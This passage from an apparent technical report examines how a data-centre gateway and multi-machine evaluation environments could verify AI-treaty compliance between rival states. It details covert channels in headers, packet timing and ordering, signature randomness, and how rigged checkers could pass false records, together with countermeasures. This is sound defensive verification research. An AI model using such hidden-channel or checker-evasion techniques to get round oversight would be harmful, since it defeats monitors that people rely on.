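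For this to work, the wallet has to close Simmons's channel, which it can do by taking part in every random choice. With an ElGamal signature, the observer picks a number r₀ and commits to it by sending the wallet x₀ = w^(r₀) mod p. The wallet replies with a random number r₁. The observer must then sign with r = r₀ + r₁, and the wallet confirms this by checking that x equals x₀ · w^(r₁) modulo p. If r shares a factor with p − 1, the observer reveals r₀ to prove it and they start again. Once r is fixed, only one value of y satisfies the signature equation, so the observer has no choice left that could carry a message.

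### Where the gateway sits

The Secure Gateway Device, designed by Cankaya and colleagues, sits on the links between a data centre's AI servers and the outside world. A packet carrying part of an answer to a customer has a header, which tells the network where to deliver it, and a payload, which contains the text. The packet passes through the gateway before it reaches the computers that encrypt it for the internet, so the gateway can read it. Requests travel the same path in reverse. If the Prover also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted form and the Prover keeps the keys for later checks.

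Information could leak in two ways. The Prover's servers might hide the results of undeclared work in the outgoing traffic, which would defeat correctness. The Verifier's hardware inside the gateway might send out the Prover's secrets, which would defeat secrecy.

### Rewriting the header

The packet first passes through an active warden, a device that inspects and rewrites traffic to stop the Prover's servers from hiding messages in the header.

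The sender can freely choose the values of some header fields. Every connection has a port number, for example, and a sender that picks port 5001 instead of 5000 has sent one bit to anyone who knows the code. At 1,000 connections a second, one bit per connection comes to about 10 megabytes a day. A server that opens a connection itself can usually choose from about 28,000 port numbers, which gives it nearly 15 bits per connection. The sender also chooses the 32-bit number from which TCP, the internet's main delivery protocol, starts counting the data in a connection.

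The warden sets unused padding to zero and replaces the freely chosen fields with values of its own. It must then adjust later packets to keep the connection working. If the server starts counting at 1,000 and the warden changes this to 7,000, the warden must add 6,000 to the count on every later outgoing packet and subtract 6,000 from every incoming acknowledgement. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection. Researchers have already built a warden from a programmable network switch. It tracks 200,000 connections at once, which would take about 40 megabytes at 200 bytes each.

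Earlier wardens had to belong to someone the defender trusted. In this design, each side has its own device that monitors the warden's output through a passive splitter and checks every rewritten field against the value it should have. If the Prover built the warden and hid a message in a port number, the Verifier's device would detect it. The Prover needs the same assurance about a warden built by the Verifier, because the rewritten packets go out to the internet, where the Verifier could be reading them.

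### Random values that neither side chooses

The warden can't fill every field by a fixed rule. If outsiders could predict the starting numbers of TCP connections, they could inject false data or take a connection over. The values therefore have to be random, but whoever chose them could use them to send messages, just as Simmons's sensor used r. Cankaya and colleagues have the two sides choose them together in a coin-flip protocol:

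1. The Prover's device and the Verifier's device each generate a list of random values.
2. Each device sends the other a commitment to its list.
3. Once both commitments have arrived, each device reveals its list, and the other checks it against the commitment.
4. Both devices combine the lists bit by bit with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

If the Prover's value is 10110010 and the Verifier's is 01101001, their XOR is 11011011. This result is uniformly random if either value is, provided neither side knew the other's value when it picked its own. The commitments have to come first because a Prover that saw the Verifier's value before choosing its own could produce any result by choosing the XOR of that result and the Verifier's value.

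The commitment also has to cover something too long to guess. A port number has only 65,536 possible values, so the other side could quickly hash them all and find the match. Committing to a long list, or adding random padding to the value, prevents this.

The two devices generate the values in bulk and the warden uses them in order, so packets don't have to wait for a coin flip. A side that disliked a result could still refuse to reveal its list, but the other side would see the refusal, and the refusing side would lose the whole batch.

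### Hashing the payload

The payload goes to a hash processor that the Verifier relies on. The processor computes a hash over a fixed group of packets, which commits the Prover to the text they carry. The hash covers only the payload, so it doesn't change when the header is rewritten.

Covering more packets with each hash reduces storage but increases the recomputation needed per challenge. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token (a word or part of a word) in each, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave in succession. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so if the Verifier challenges that hash, the Prover has to bring both prompts into the evaluation environment. A single hash could cover a month of traffic, but checking it would mean repeating a month of work.

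At the other extreme, with one hash per token, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would produce 6.3 × 10^15 hashes a year. The Verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes, and the Prover 1,260 petabytes of original text. Hard drives for the Prover's share would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They consider these figures a pessimistic upper limit, since hashing tokens in larger groups and compression could reduce the storage by orders of magnitude.

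Very small groups would also endanger the Prover's secrets, even if every device were honest. A language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the Verifier could hash every possible token and see which hash matched. A fast Bitcoin-mining chip makes about 5 × 10^20 guesses a month, enough to recover almost any sequence of up to about four tokens. Real text is more predictable, which puts longer sequences at risk. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, the chip could recover sequences of fewer than seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

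### Getting the hash out of the building

The Verifier's hash processor has now read the Prover's text and must send 256 bits to the Verifier. An encrypted piece of a stolen model would look as random as a hash, so the Prover can't tell them apart by inspection. Instead, a passive splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the Prover a copy of everything the processor sends, and the Prover compares it with hashes computed from its own record of the traffic. Each group of packets has exactly one correct hash, so the processor has none of the freedom that Simmons exploited. The processor doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry a message. In the MIRI draft, Cankaya has both sides note the time when a hash arrives.

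To protect its secrets, the Prover should finish this comparison before the hash leaves the building. If it checks only afterwards, a false hash could already have carried 256 bits of a secret to the Verifier. Checking first lets the Prover block a false hash, though it adds a short delay.

Even when the hashes are correct, the processor could encode a message in how it sends them, by varying the gaps between hashes or slightly altering the light's wavelength or polarisation. The hashes therefore pass next through the Timing Warden, a re-timing stage that the Prover controls. According to Cankaya, such a stage can convert the light into an electrical signal and then use the Prover's own laser to send the bits again, in batches or at random moments. The new signal carries the same bits without the irregularities in the original light.

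The Prover could use the Timing Warden to change a hash to match a doctored record. A second splitter therefore sends a copy of the Timing Warden's output back to the Verifier's hash processor, which compares the copy with what it originally sent.

But if the processor finds a difference, it has to tell the Verifier, and the only link to the Verifier runs through the Timing Warden. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open research questions. The processor could instead sign its hashes, as the taps in the MIRI draft do. The Prover can't forge the signature, so the Verifier would notice an altered hash without any alarm. But a signature like ElGamal's would reopen Simmons's channel, since the Prover can't see how the processor chose r. The processor would have to use a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, or choose r jointly with the Prover as in the wallet.

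Both sides still rely on the splitters. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that light passes from one into the other. It has no logic that could favour either side, and Cankaya argues that inspectors can check it with a microscope. If they need to take it apart, they can swap in a spare and send the original to a laboratory.

The Verifier's challenges travel into the building over a fibre, and the Prover needs to know that nothing travels back out along it. A data diode is a link that carries information only one way. An optical isolator can serve as one by blocking light in the reverse direction. Cankaya would add further barriers by using a sender that has a laser but no receiver, and a receiver that has no laser. The Prover can also put splitters on the fibre to watch for light travelling the wrong way.

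### How much timing can carry

The Prover's servers could also signal to an outside accomplice through the timing of customer traffic, so the active warden collects the packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule. With a window of 10 milliseconds, the accomplice can no longer see exactly when the servers sent each packet, but can still see how many packets the servers sent in each window.

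A link running at 100 gigabits a second can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in one window. By choosing how many to send, the Prover can leak up to log₂(625,000), or about 19 bits, per window. That is 1,900 bits a second, or roughly 20 megabytes a day. Leaking a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 130 years, but thousands of pages of text could leak in a day.

The 19-bit figure covers only the number of packets. Their order can carry much more. Cankaya and colleagues call it the dominant channel because the Prover controls every connection leaving the data centre and can interleave them as it likes. For instance, 1,000 packets from 1,000 different connections can leave in 1,000! orders, enough to encode about 8,500 bits.

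The remedy is to fix the number of packets each connection sends in each window and have the warden assign the order of the connections. The Prover could then signal only by opening and closing connections, which carries far less information. Cankaya and colleagues don't give a figure for the remaining capacity.

Cleaning up headers and timing doesn't change the text, and by one estimate the model's answers could carry far more hidden information than all the other remaining channels. The Prover can also signal by faking hardware failures. The gateway doesn't limit hidden messages travelling into the data centre either, since users can write whatever they like in a prompt.

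### What exists so far

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They say the whole arrangement still needs to be tested empirically and that specialists should try to break it.

The components are more mature. The warden built from a network switch worked at 100 gigabits a second. For hashing, Cankaya and colleagues propose field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. This makes sabotage at the factory harder, because the saboteur doesn't know what circuit the chip will later contain. They estimate that an FPGA costing around $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second with about 13% of its logic. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of FPGA taps to record trading traffic. But Cankaya notes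 that nobody has yet built an active warden in FPGA logic, and he thinks a treaty would probably require one.

A demonstration could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The demonstration would not test their largest assumption, that no information leaves the building except through the gateway. They rely on physical security to prevent leaks through radio signals, power lines and other paths.

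### The cut sets

The analysis below assumes this isolation. It also assumes that the hashes are unsigned and that the Prover checks each hash before releasing it. Correctness here means that the committed record matches the traffic and that nothing unrecorded leaves with it.

| Property | Cut set | What the party at risk depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | {Verifier's hash processor} | its own processor |
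| Correctness | {Prover's Timing Warden, second splitter} | the splitter |
| Correctness | {Prover's Timing Warden, alarm channel} | the alarm channel |
| Correctness | {active warden, Verifier's header check} | its own check |
| Secrecy | {Verifier's hash processor, Prover's hash check} | its own check |
| Secrecy | {Verifier's hash processor, Prover's Timing Warden} | its own Timing Warden |
| Secrecy | {active warden, Prover's header check} | its own check |

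Each side's header check includes its own random number generator, since a side with predictable numbers would let its opponent control the coin flips.

With an unguarded output, the Verifier's chip could break secrecy alone. Now something that the Prover controls has to fail as well. No processor is a cut set for both sides by itself, as the shared chip was. But requiring two failures protects the Prover less than it seems to, because the Prover must assume that the hash processor is already working against it. In practice, the Prover's secrecy depends on its own check and its own Timing Warden, with no backup.

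The Verifier's position is weaker in one respect because everything passes through the Prover's building. The Prover can read the hashes inside its own Timing Warden even if the first splitter fails, but the Verifier sees the Timing Warden's output only through the second splitter and can act on it only if the alarm gets out. Without a working alarm channel, the Timing Warden could break correctness by itself. With signed hashes, correctness would no longer depend on the splitter or the alarm channel, provided the signatures cannot carry hidden messages.

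The secrecy entries also assume that the hash processor stays in the building. It could store what it reads, so if the Verifier took it away for repair or inspection, the Prover's data could leave with it despite any checks on the fibre. The Prover would have to insist on keeping or destroying every device that had access to its data.

The Prover can check the hash processor's output only because the Prover has the same input and only one output is correct. In the evaluation environment, the Verifier's machine has to rerun an AI model and evaluate the result. The Prover can check that work in the same way only if its own machine produces exactly the same answer from the same records.

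## Repeating the computation on several machines before releasing a verdict

Cankaya designs the evaluation environment around this kind of comparison. He recommends at least three small clusters of computers, each acting as one machine, in an isolated area inside the Prover's data centre. The Prover relies on one cluster, the Verifier on another, and a third party, perhaps a neutral state, on the third.

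Splitters give every machine an identical copy of all incoming data, and each machine runs the full check independently. The machines compare their results inside the air gap, the physical separation that keeps them off every other network. The verdict leaves only if the results match. It travels on a fibre that splits, so both sides receive the same message.

The machines should have different chips, suppliers and software, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. Cankaya cites a precedent called N-Variant Systems, which runs deliberately different versions of a program and withholds the output until they agree. An attacker then needs a single input that defeats every version. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft also compare the outputs of redundant computers before acting on them, though usually to guard against faults rather than attacks. The three-machine environment is still a proposal.

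### One request from challenge to verdict

Suppose a customer asked a model a question three weeks ago. The request and the answer crossed the network tap along with file transfers, administrators' logins and other customers' traffic. The tap hashed all of this as one stream, so no hash covers the request alone.

The Prover's list of claims, called the manifest, must state which data each hash covers, for example that hashes 5,001 to 5,040 cover the answer to request 88. The Prover can give the Verifier a public version with broad labels, such as "file download" or "answer to a prompt", so that the Verifier can choose what kind of record to challenge. The Prover keeps the detailed version until a challenge. The evaluation environment checks the labels against the data, so nobody has to trust them.

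To challenge the request, the Verifier sends the relevant hashes into the environment over the one-way fibre. The Prover supplies the original traffic that was hashed, the matching part of the manifest and the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the software versions and the number of requests the chip was processing together.

Each machine checks the traffic against the challenged hashes, reassembles the packets into a request and an answer, and checks that both fit the manifest. Then it repeats the computation.

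If the machine reproduces the recorded answer, it screens the work against the rules. Some rules, such as a ban on helping with fraud, require judgement. Cankaya leaves the choice of screening software open and suggests that language models could act as "inspector agents". In Agentic Witnessing, a protocol he cites, a language model reads private files and returns only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

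If each party wrote its own screening program, inspectors could disagree about a borderline case even if all of them were honest. The parties could avoid this by approving one program for all three machines, but a flaw in it would then affect every machine. They can later replace the program and run old records through the new version, so a Prover that disguises forbidden work also has to evade detection by future versions.

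The machines then compare their verdicts. If all three agree, the environment releases a short message, which might contain only the challenged hashes if nothing is wrong, or point to the hashes of the suspicious data if something is. The format must be this restricted because any freedom in the wording could carry hidden information. Like the tap's hashes, the message passes through equipment that removes signals hidden in its timing or its light.

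### When the process stops early

The earliest the process can stop is when the Prover supplies the data. Missing or altered data counts as a failed challenge, so an honest Prover has a strong reason to keep backups.

The process can also stop because the data is genuine but recomputing with the claimed model doesn't reproduce the recorded output. Cankaya lists several possible explanations: the Prover supplied false technical details, the equipment had a problem, or the workload wasn't what the Prover claimed. The mismatch calls for an investigation but isn't proof of cheating.

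Finally, the machines may disagree with one another. Suppose the recorded answer is "Paris", and two machines compute "Paris" while the third computes "Lyon". Under Cankaya's rule, the two can't outvote the third, so no verdict is released and the disagreement triggers an investigation. If all three had computed "Lyon", they would have agreed that the output wasn't reproduced.

Cankaya considers the form of an investigation partly a political question and leaves it out of his design. He notes that a machine could disagree on purpose to send the Verifier one bit with each fault. The two sides would need to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

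### What each release rule requires

Cankaya's rule requires all the machines' results to match. An alternative is to accept any two matching results out of three, as in Petrie and Aarne's option of buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers. The table below is this report's own analysis of these rules, not Cankaya's.

Each party has to assume that its opponent's machine is already subverted. The table shows which other machines an attacker would have to subvert, so it leaves out the Prover's machine when the danger is a false "compliant" verdict and the Verifier's when the danger is a leak. The table applies when every machine receives the same genuine input, the outgoing link works, and data can leak only through the verdict.

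| Release rule | Needed for a false "compliant" | Needed for a leak in the verdict | Able to block a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's machine decides alone | Verifier's machine | nothing more | Verifier's machine |
| Prover's and Verifier's machines must agree | Verifier's machine | Prover's machine | either machine |
| All three must agree | Verifier's and third party's machines | Prover's and third party's machines | any one machine |
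| Any two of the three must agree | Verifier's or third party's machine | Prover's or third party's machine | any two machines |

The second machine, which belongs to the Prover, protects secrecy but doesn't make a false "compliant" any harder to obtain. If the Verifier's machine decided alone, it could leak information through the verdict. For example, it might report "non-compliant" whenever a certain name appeared in a customer's prompt, and "compliant" otherwise. The Prover could read the message but couldn't tell whether the verdict was true. With its own machine, the Prover can compute the correct verdict and block any message that differs from it.

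Requiring the machines to agree also gives the Prover a veto. If it is about to be exposed, it can make its own machine return a different result, so that the check reports an unexplained fault instead of a damaging verdict. The investigation that follows will deter this only if it can establish which machine was wrong.

When all three machines must agree before a verdict is released, the third machine gives each side a backup. A Prover that found a secret flaw in the Verifier's machine would still need to find one in the third party's machine to get a false verdict released. In a dispute, the third result also gives investigators some evidence about which of the other two machines went wrong.

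Unanimity also limits the damage if the third party is not neutral. If it secretly sides with the Verifier, the Prover's machine can still stop a leak, and if it sides with the Prover, the Verifier's machine can still stop a false "compliant" verdict. Either way, the other side loses the third machine as a backup but is no worse off than with two machines.

Under the two-of-three rule, the third party would hold the deciding vote. Together with the Prover, it could clear any violation, and together with the Verifier, it could release any message the format allowed. The Verifier would be more exposed to false verdicts than if its own machine decided alone, because a machine it doesn't control could help produce one. By the cut-set test, the majority rule requires both sides to trust the third party.

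The majority rule has the advantage of tolerating faults. Suppose each of three machines independently fails on 1% of challenges, and faulty machines never happen to agree. Out of 3,000 challenges a day, requiring unanimity would stop about 89, and the majority rule would stop about one. A majority rule is attractive for aircraft, which need a command from their computers even when one has failed. A treaty verdict can usually wait, and the Verifier can challenge other records in the meantime. But if 89 challenges a day stopped for innocent reasons, a few deliberate stoppages would be hard to notice.

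Unanimity is also easier to build than a majority rule. Each party could own one of a series of gates on the outgoing fibre, so that any party could stop a message. A majority rule needs either a vote counter that both sides trust or routes that bypass the outvoted party's gate. Even then, the Prover might be able to block the verdict, because its own Timing Warden forwards the signal. The Verifier would notice that a verdict was missing, but a majority vote couldn't guarantee its release.

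### Using only one machine

Designs with one recomputing machine avoid disagreements between machines, but they need another way to protect one of the parties. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes sending all traffic from the Prover's servers through a "verifier interlock" that records commitments to the encrypted data. The Verifier then picks outputs at random, and the Prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well.

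This approach limits hidden information without requiring an exact match. Suppose the permitted computation narrows each token of an answer to two equally likely candidates. The Prover could hide one bit in each token by choosing between them. If the computation predicts the token exactly, the Prover can't hide any information in that choice. The better the prediction, the less information from undeclared work the Prover can hide in the answer.

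The proposal offers two ways to recompute the output on a physical machine without exposing the Prover's secrets. Either the Prover recomputes it inside an enclosure that the Verifier controls, or the Verifier recomputes it inside an enclosure that the Prover controls.

If the machine is the Prover's, the weights and customer data never have to enter a processor the Prover distrusts. But the Verifier then has to rely on a result from its opponent's machine. The enclosure can cut the machine off from outside help, but it can't by itself establish which program ran. A rigged machine that already held the recorded answer could repeat it. The enclosure also poses a risk to the Prover, because the Verifier could hide sensors in its walls to pick up the machine's radio emissions.

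If the computation runs on the Verifier's machine, the Verifier has good reason to believe the result. But the Prover has given its secrets to a machine it doesn't trust and depends on the enclosure to contain them. The enclosure can block radio signals and restrict the output to a single word. Without a second computation, though, the Prover can't tell whether that word is the true verdict or a leaked answer to a question about a customer.

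A simpler plan uses one replay server that only the Verifier trusts and strictly limits what may leave it. The Verifier can see which program and weights the server runs and compare them with the approved list. No other machine has to produce a matching result, so neither the Prover's machine nor a third party's can block the verdict.

Like limiting packet timing, this plan relies on a narrow channel being too slow for stealing a large model. Cankaya considers keeping a data centre's hidden channels below kilobits a second much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, leaking a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, or two and a half years if the model were compressed a hundredfold.

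But smaller secrets, such as customers' prompts or a description of a new training method, could still leak within a day. Rivals might accept this if their agreement already required them to share most of this information, but the limit is far too loose for an agreement meant to keep it confidential.

The single machine could instead belong to the Prover, with the Verifier seeing only commitments to the inputs and outputs. This avoids exposing secrets to a foreign machine, but the Verifier can no longer inspect the program and would have to check properties visible from outside. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes one such property: roughly, the work must divide into pieces that each take in little data, put out little data and use little computation. The paper argues that answering users' requests naturally has this property, while training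 a frontier model necessarily doesn't. This check might rule out a large training run, but it couldn't establish whether a customer used an approved model for fraud.

### Doing without a foreign machine

The remaining option in the 2026 proposal is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation gave a stated result without revealing anything else about the private data. The Prover would produce the proof on its own hardware, so no foreign machine would read the weights or the customer's request. Cankaya calls such proofs his "plan B" and would replace the evaluation environment with them if they become practical.

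Zero-knowledge proofs are slow, but proving only a random sample of the computations makes this less of a problem. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one processor could produce about 108 proofs a day, and 100 processors about 11,000. A day without a failed proof on 100 processors would rule out a violation rate above 0.028% at 95% confidence. He estimates that proofs for a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long, so 100 processors would rule out only rates above 0.28%.

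Standard proof systems of this kind hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, such as the number of layers, which a developer may also want to protect. They also calculate with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions at every step, so the proven output can differ slightly from the chip's. Imitating the chip's rounding exactly inside a proof is an unsolved problem. Both sides would also still depend on the proof software, and an error in it could let the Prover prove something false.

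### What the extra machines expose

With a third machine, two machines that the Prover distrusts read its weights and its customers' data, instead of just the Verifier's. Comparing the verdicts does not stop a machine from leaking data through radio waves or its power cable, or from storing the data until someone carries it out. Each distrusted machine could leak data in these ways without help from the others. The third machine therefore protects the Prover against leaks in the verdict but increases the risk of leaks by other routes.

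The amount of extra computing is small by comparison. Cankaya's reference fleet handles about 85,000 requests per chip per day. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take one chip less than an hour. Even if recomputation were a thousand times less efficient, each machine would need only about 35 chips. The environment also has no customers waiting for answers, so it can run slowly.

Cankaya thinks the cluster might fill only three server racks, so the parties could guard it far more closely than a whole data centre. Baker and colleagues also see a need for small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure, and list them among the infrastructure still to be built. Physical security would have to protect the Prover's secrets wherever comparing outputs can't.

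If every data centre has its own environment, sensitive data never has to leave the building, even in encrypted form, but it could leak from more places. Sharing a few environments would leave fewer sites to guard, but the Prover would have to send its secrets to them securely. Cankaya prefers to keep the data inside each facility for now and leaves open which arrangement governments would consider safe enough.

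He also leaves several practical problems open. The machines need electricity, and a power cable can carry signals. Someone has to install three machines from parties that distrust one another in one system, without giving any party a chance to tamper with the others' machines. Some device also has to put the data onto the fibre before the splitters copy it. If that device altered the input, all three machines would return the same verdict about the wrong data, although comparing the input with the challenged hashes should expose any change to the recorded traffic.

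Cankaya's rule against relying on foreign-made processors also applies to the third party, and few states can make chips that run large AI models at a useful speed. A state that both rivals accept as neutral may therefore have no suitable machine to offer, unless the environment can use AI chips that nobody trusts.

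## Trusting only a small checker

Cankaya proposes using AI chips that nobody trusts (executors), each supervised by a much simpler device (an instructor). Each party would run its own pair and trust only its instructor. A third state would need to make only the instructor, which doesn't require a leading chip factory. Nobody has built this arrangement yet.

The split exists because security and speed place conflicting demands on a chip's design. Cankaya thinks that only formally verified logic, which has a mathematical proof that it matches its specification, can resist every kind of software attack. Engineers can produce such proofs only for very small devices. A small device can compare bits, manage memory, read file headers and check that both sides have signed a program before it runs. It can't run a large AI model at a useful speed, but an off-the-shelf AI chip can.

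When the Verifier challenges an answer, the instructor receives the full record and sends the executor the request, the model and the settings, but not the recorded answer. The executor runs the model and returns its result, and the instructor compares it with the recorded answer. A rigged executor that had the recorded answer could return it without running anything. Cankaya argues that withholding the answer means the executor can pass only by computing correctly.

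### Whether withholding the answer works

The argument is sound if the executor has no other way to get the answer. But the Prover supplies the inputs, and the executor may secretly help the Prover. This could happen if China checked an American data centre using American AI chips as executors. Cankaya doesn't discuss this case, so the problem and the remedies described here are inferences from his design.

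The Prover writes the technical details for the rerun after it knows the answer, so it could hide a copy of the answer in them. A rigged executor would find the copy and return it, and the instructor would report a match. A 300-token answer, drawn from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, takes at most about 5,300 bits, or 660 bytes. If the rerun also needs the other requests that the chip was processing at the time, the Prover could use those to hide data too. The challenged request itself is harder to use because it normally crosses the network tap before the answer exists.

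Some fast methods of recomputation require giving the executor the answer. A language model can process a finished text in a single pass, predicting each token from the ones before it. This is much faster than regenerating the text token by token, but it puts the answer in the executor's input. The instructor can then withhold only the model's internal values, so the Prover must also have committed to some of those.

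Screening is even harder. The instructor can check a rerun by comparing the result with a recorded answer. But when the executor runs a program to judge whether the work was fraudulent, there is no recorded verdict to compare against, so a rigged executor could report that all the work is legitimate.

The instructor could reduce the room for hidden messages by accepting technical details only in a fixed format. If the format allowed 1,000 combinations of settings, the settings could carry only about 10 bits. The instructor could also send the same inputs to a second executor from a different manufacturer. The Prover could then pass a false record only if it had rigged both chips to find the same hidden message. Comparing the two executors' judgements would also help with screening.

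The Verifier could also mix in test requests whose answers it had already computed on slow hardware that it trusts. These would expose an executor that often returns wrong results, but not one that cheats only when it finds the Prover's hidden message. The instructor could try to catch that executor by changing a word in a challenged request and sending it again, since an executor that copied the hidden answer would return the old text. A more careful saboteur would make the hidden message depend on the exact wording of the request, so that any change disabled it, which means test inputs make cheating harder but don't rule it out.

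### Checking a processor's work as it leaves

A more reliable approach is to check the executor's arithmetic, so that the executor gains nothing from knowing the answer. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) is based on the observation that checking a computation can be much simpler than performing it. In its system, TrustGuard, a small device called the Sentry controls the only path between an untrusted computer and the outside world. The Sentry lets data out only if the data resulted from the correct execution of approved software.

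The untrusted processor runs the program at full speed and sends the Sentry a record of each instruction's result. The Sentry repeats the arithmetic on its own circuits. If the processor multiplies 6 by 7 and reports 41, the Sentry detects the error and blocks any output that depends on it. The record already contains the inputs to every instruction, so the Sentry can check many instructions in parallel instead of waiting for each to finish. It can therefore run at a much lower clock speed than the processor. To check data in memory, the Sentry uses a tree of cryptographic checksums and keeps only the top of the tree in its own storage. Output waits in a buffer until all the relevant checks have passed.

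In simulations of a single-core processor, the Sentry reduced performance by less than 15%. Cankaya reports that an FPGA prototype needed 3,543 lines of hardware description code, which he considers small enough for formal verification.

Zhang and colleagues exclude several threats that matter between rival states. TrustGuard doesn't stop leaks through timing or energy use, and it assumes that attackers can't physically reach the Sentry. It also requires a processor modified to send the Sentry a record of its work, which an off-the-shelf AI chip wouldn't do. The Sentry avoids most of a processor's complexity but still repeats the arithmetic, so an AI chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need a checker with similar arithmetic capacity.

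*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) considers how a slow chip could check a fast one. An ASIC is a chip designed for one task. At the time, only five countries had cutting-edge chip factories within their borders. A buyer who distrusts advanced foreign factories could have the chip made in an older domestic one, but the paper estimates that this could worsen performance by a factor of up to 100 million, counting speed, chip area and energy together. The paper instead proposes having the advanced factory make a fast, untrusted chip that computes both the result and a proof that it is correct. A trusted chip from the older factory then checks the proof.

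This is worthwhile only if the two chips together cost less to run than doing the computation directly on the trusted chip. Wahby and colleagues designed both chips in a system called Zebra and found that it met this condition for some real computations. As Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, the comparison left out the cost of the preparatory computing needed before the trusted chip can check anything.

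### A shortcut for matrix multiplication

Most of the work in running a large language model consists of multiplying matrices, for which there is a particularly simple check. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised it in the 1970s. Suppose the executor receives two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and claims that their product is C. The instructor picks a column of n random numbers, r, and tests whether

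A(Br) = Cr.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the executor returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. The instructor picks r = (3, 5). Then Br is (45, 61) and A(Br) is (167, 379), while Cr is (167, 384). The second entries differ, so C is wrong.

The test is fast because it never multiplies two matrices together. Repeating the product in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, or about 69 billion at n = 4,096. The test instead multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3n² multiplications, or about 50 million, roughly 1,400 times fewer.

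The test can miss an error, but only with a small probability that the instructor controls. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry, say in column j. The test misses the error only if that row times r is zero. Once the other numbers in r are fixed, at most one value of the jth number makes this happen. If the instructor draws each number from s possible values, the chance of missing the error is at most 1/s. With two possible values, it is at most one half, and 20 independent tests bring it below one in a million. The instructor must keep r secret until the executor has returned C, because an executor that knew r could construct a false C that passes.

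If the instructor checks every matrix product this way and recomputes the simpler steps in between, it no longer needs to withhold the answer. An executor that has found the Prover's hidden copy still can't get from the real inputs to the false answer without at least one wrong step. The same check works for a screening program that is itself a language model, but it shows only that the program ran correctly, not that its judgement was right.

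The plain test saves work only when the executor processes many tokens together. When the executor writes one token at a time, each step multiplies a matrix by a single column, and the test takes slightly more work than the step itself. But the model's weights stay fixed, so the instructor can multiply a secret random row r by the weight matrix W once, in advance, and store the result. When the executor later claims that Wb = c, the instructor compares (rW)b with rc. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 17 million.

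Such an instructor would be more complicated than one that only compares answers. It would have to read the model's weights and all the intermediate results, and carry out the steps between the matrix products. Its logic could stay simple, but it would need a fast connection to a large memory.

### What rounding does to the test

The test assumes exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. With four significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. The test adds the numbers in a different order from the original multiplication, so A(Br) and Cr will usually differ slightly even when the executor is honest.

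The instructor therefore has to allow a margin of error, which a dishonest executor can exploit. Suppose n = 4,096, each number in r is +1 or −1, and each entry of C has an independent rounding error of typical size δ. The errors in one row then add up to about √4,096 × δ, or 64δ, so the instructor has to accept differences of at least this size to avoid rejecting honest work. A dishonest executor could then change one entry by dozens of times the normal rounding error without much risk of being caught. Small changes like this could alter which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

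The instructor can't remove the margin by imitating the chip's rounding exactly, because it would have to repeat the original additions in their original order, and the test is fast only because it avoids doing that. The test is exact with whole numbers, but a model converted to whole numbers may not give the same answer that the Prover's chips recorded.

### Checking only part of the computation

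The checker can also save work by checking only a few steps chosen at random. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues have the untrusted computer commit to every intermediate value in the model's calculation. The checker picks one value in the output and asks for all the values that fed into it. It confirms that they produce the chosen value, then picks one of them at random and repeats this until it reaches the input.

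Checking isolated values didn't work as well as checking a path through all the layers. When the untrusted computer used a different model, the discrepancies typically appeared only in the later layers. A path always reaches those layers, but a random check of a single value may land in an early layer, where it would usually pass.

Committing to the values and opening a few of them takes milliseconds, while a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. Anchuri and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, and the forgeries they tried failed. But the formal guarantee only covers cheating by substituting a model that behaves substantially differently. The evidence that the method protects against other kinds of cheating comes from those experiments, and a state could devise better forgeries. The method also reveals the opened values, which would be less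 of a problem inside an evaluation environment, where the instructor already has access to the Prover's data.

They also describe a procedure for two computers that disagree, which would suit an instructor with two executors. The instructor repeatedly halves the range of steps it has to search until it finds the first step where the two calculations differ, then checks only that step. This takes about 30 rounds for a calculation of a billion steps. If at least one executor is honest, the instructor can identify the correct result without repeating the whole calculation.

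### Zero-knowledge proofs

All of these checkers have to read at least some of the Prover's data. Zero-knowledge proofs take the idea of a small checker to its limit, because the Verifier runs only a program that checks the proof, and none of its devices has to read the data.

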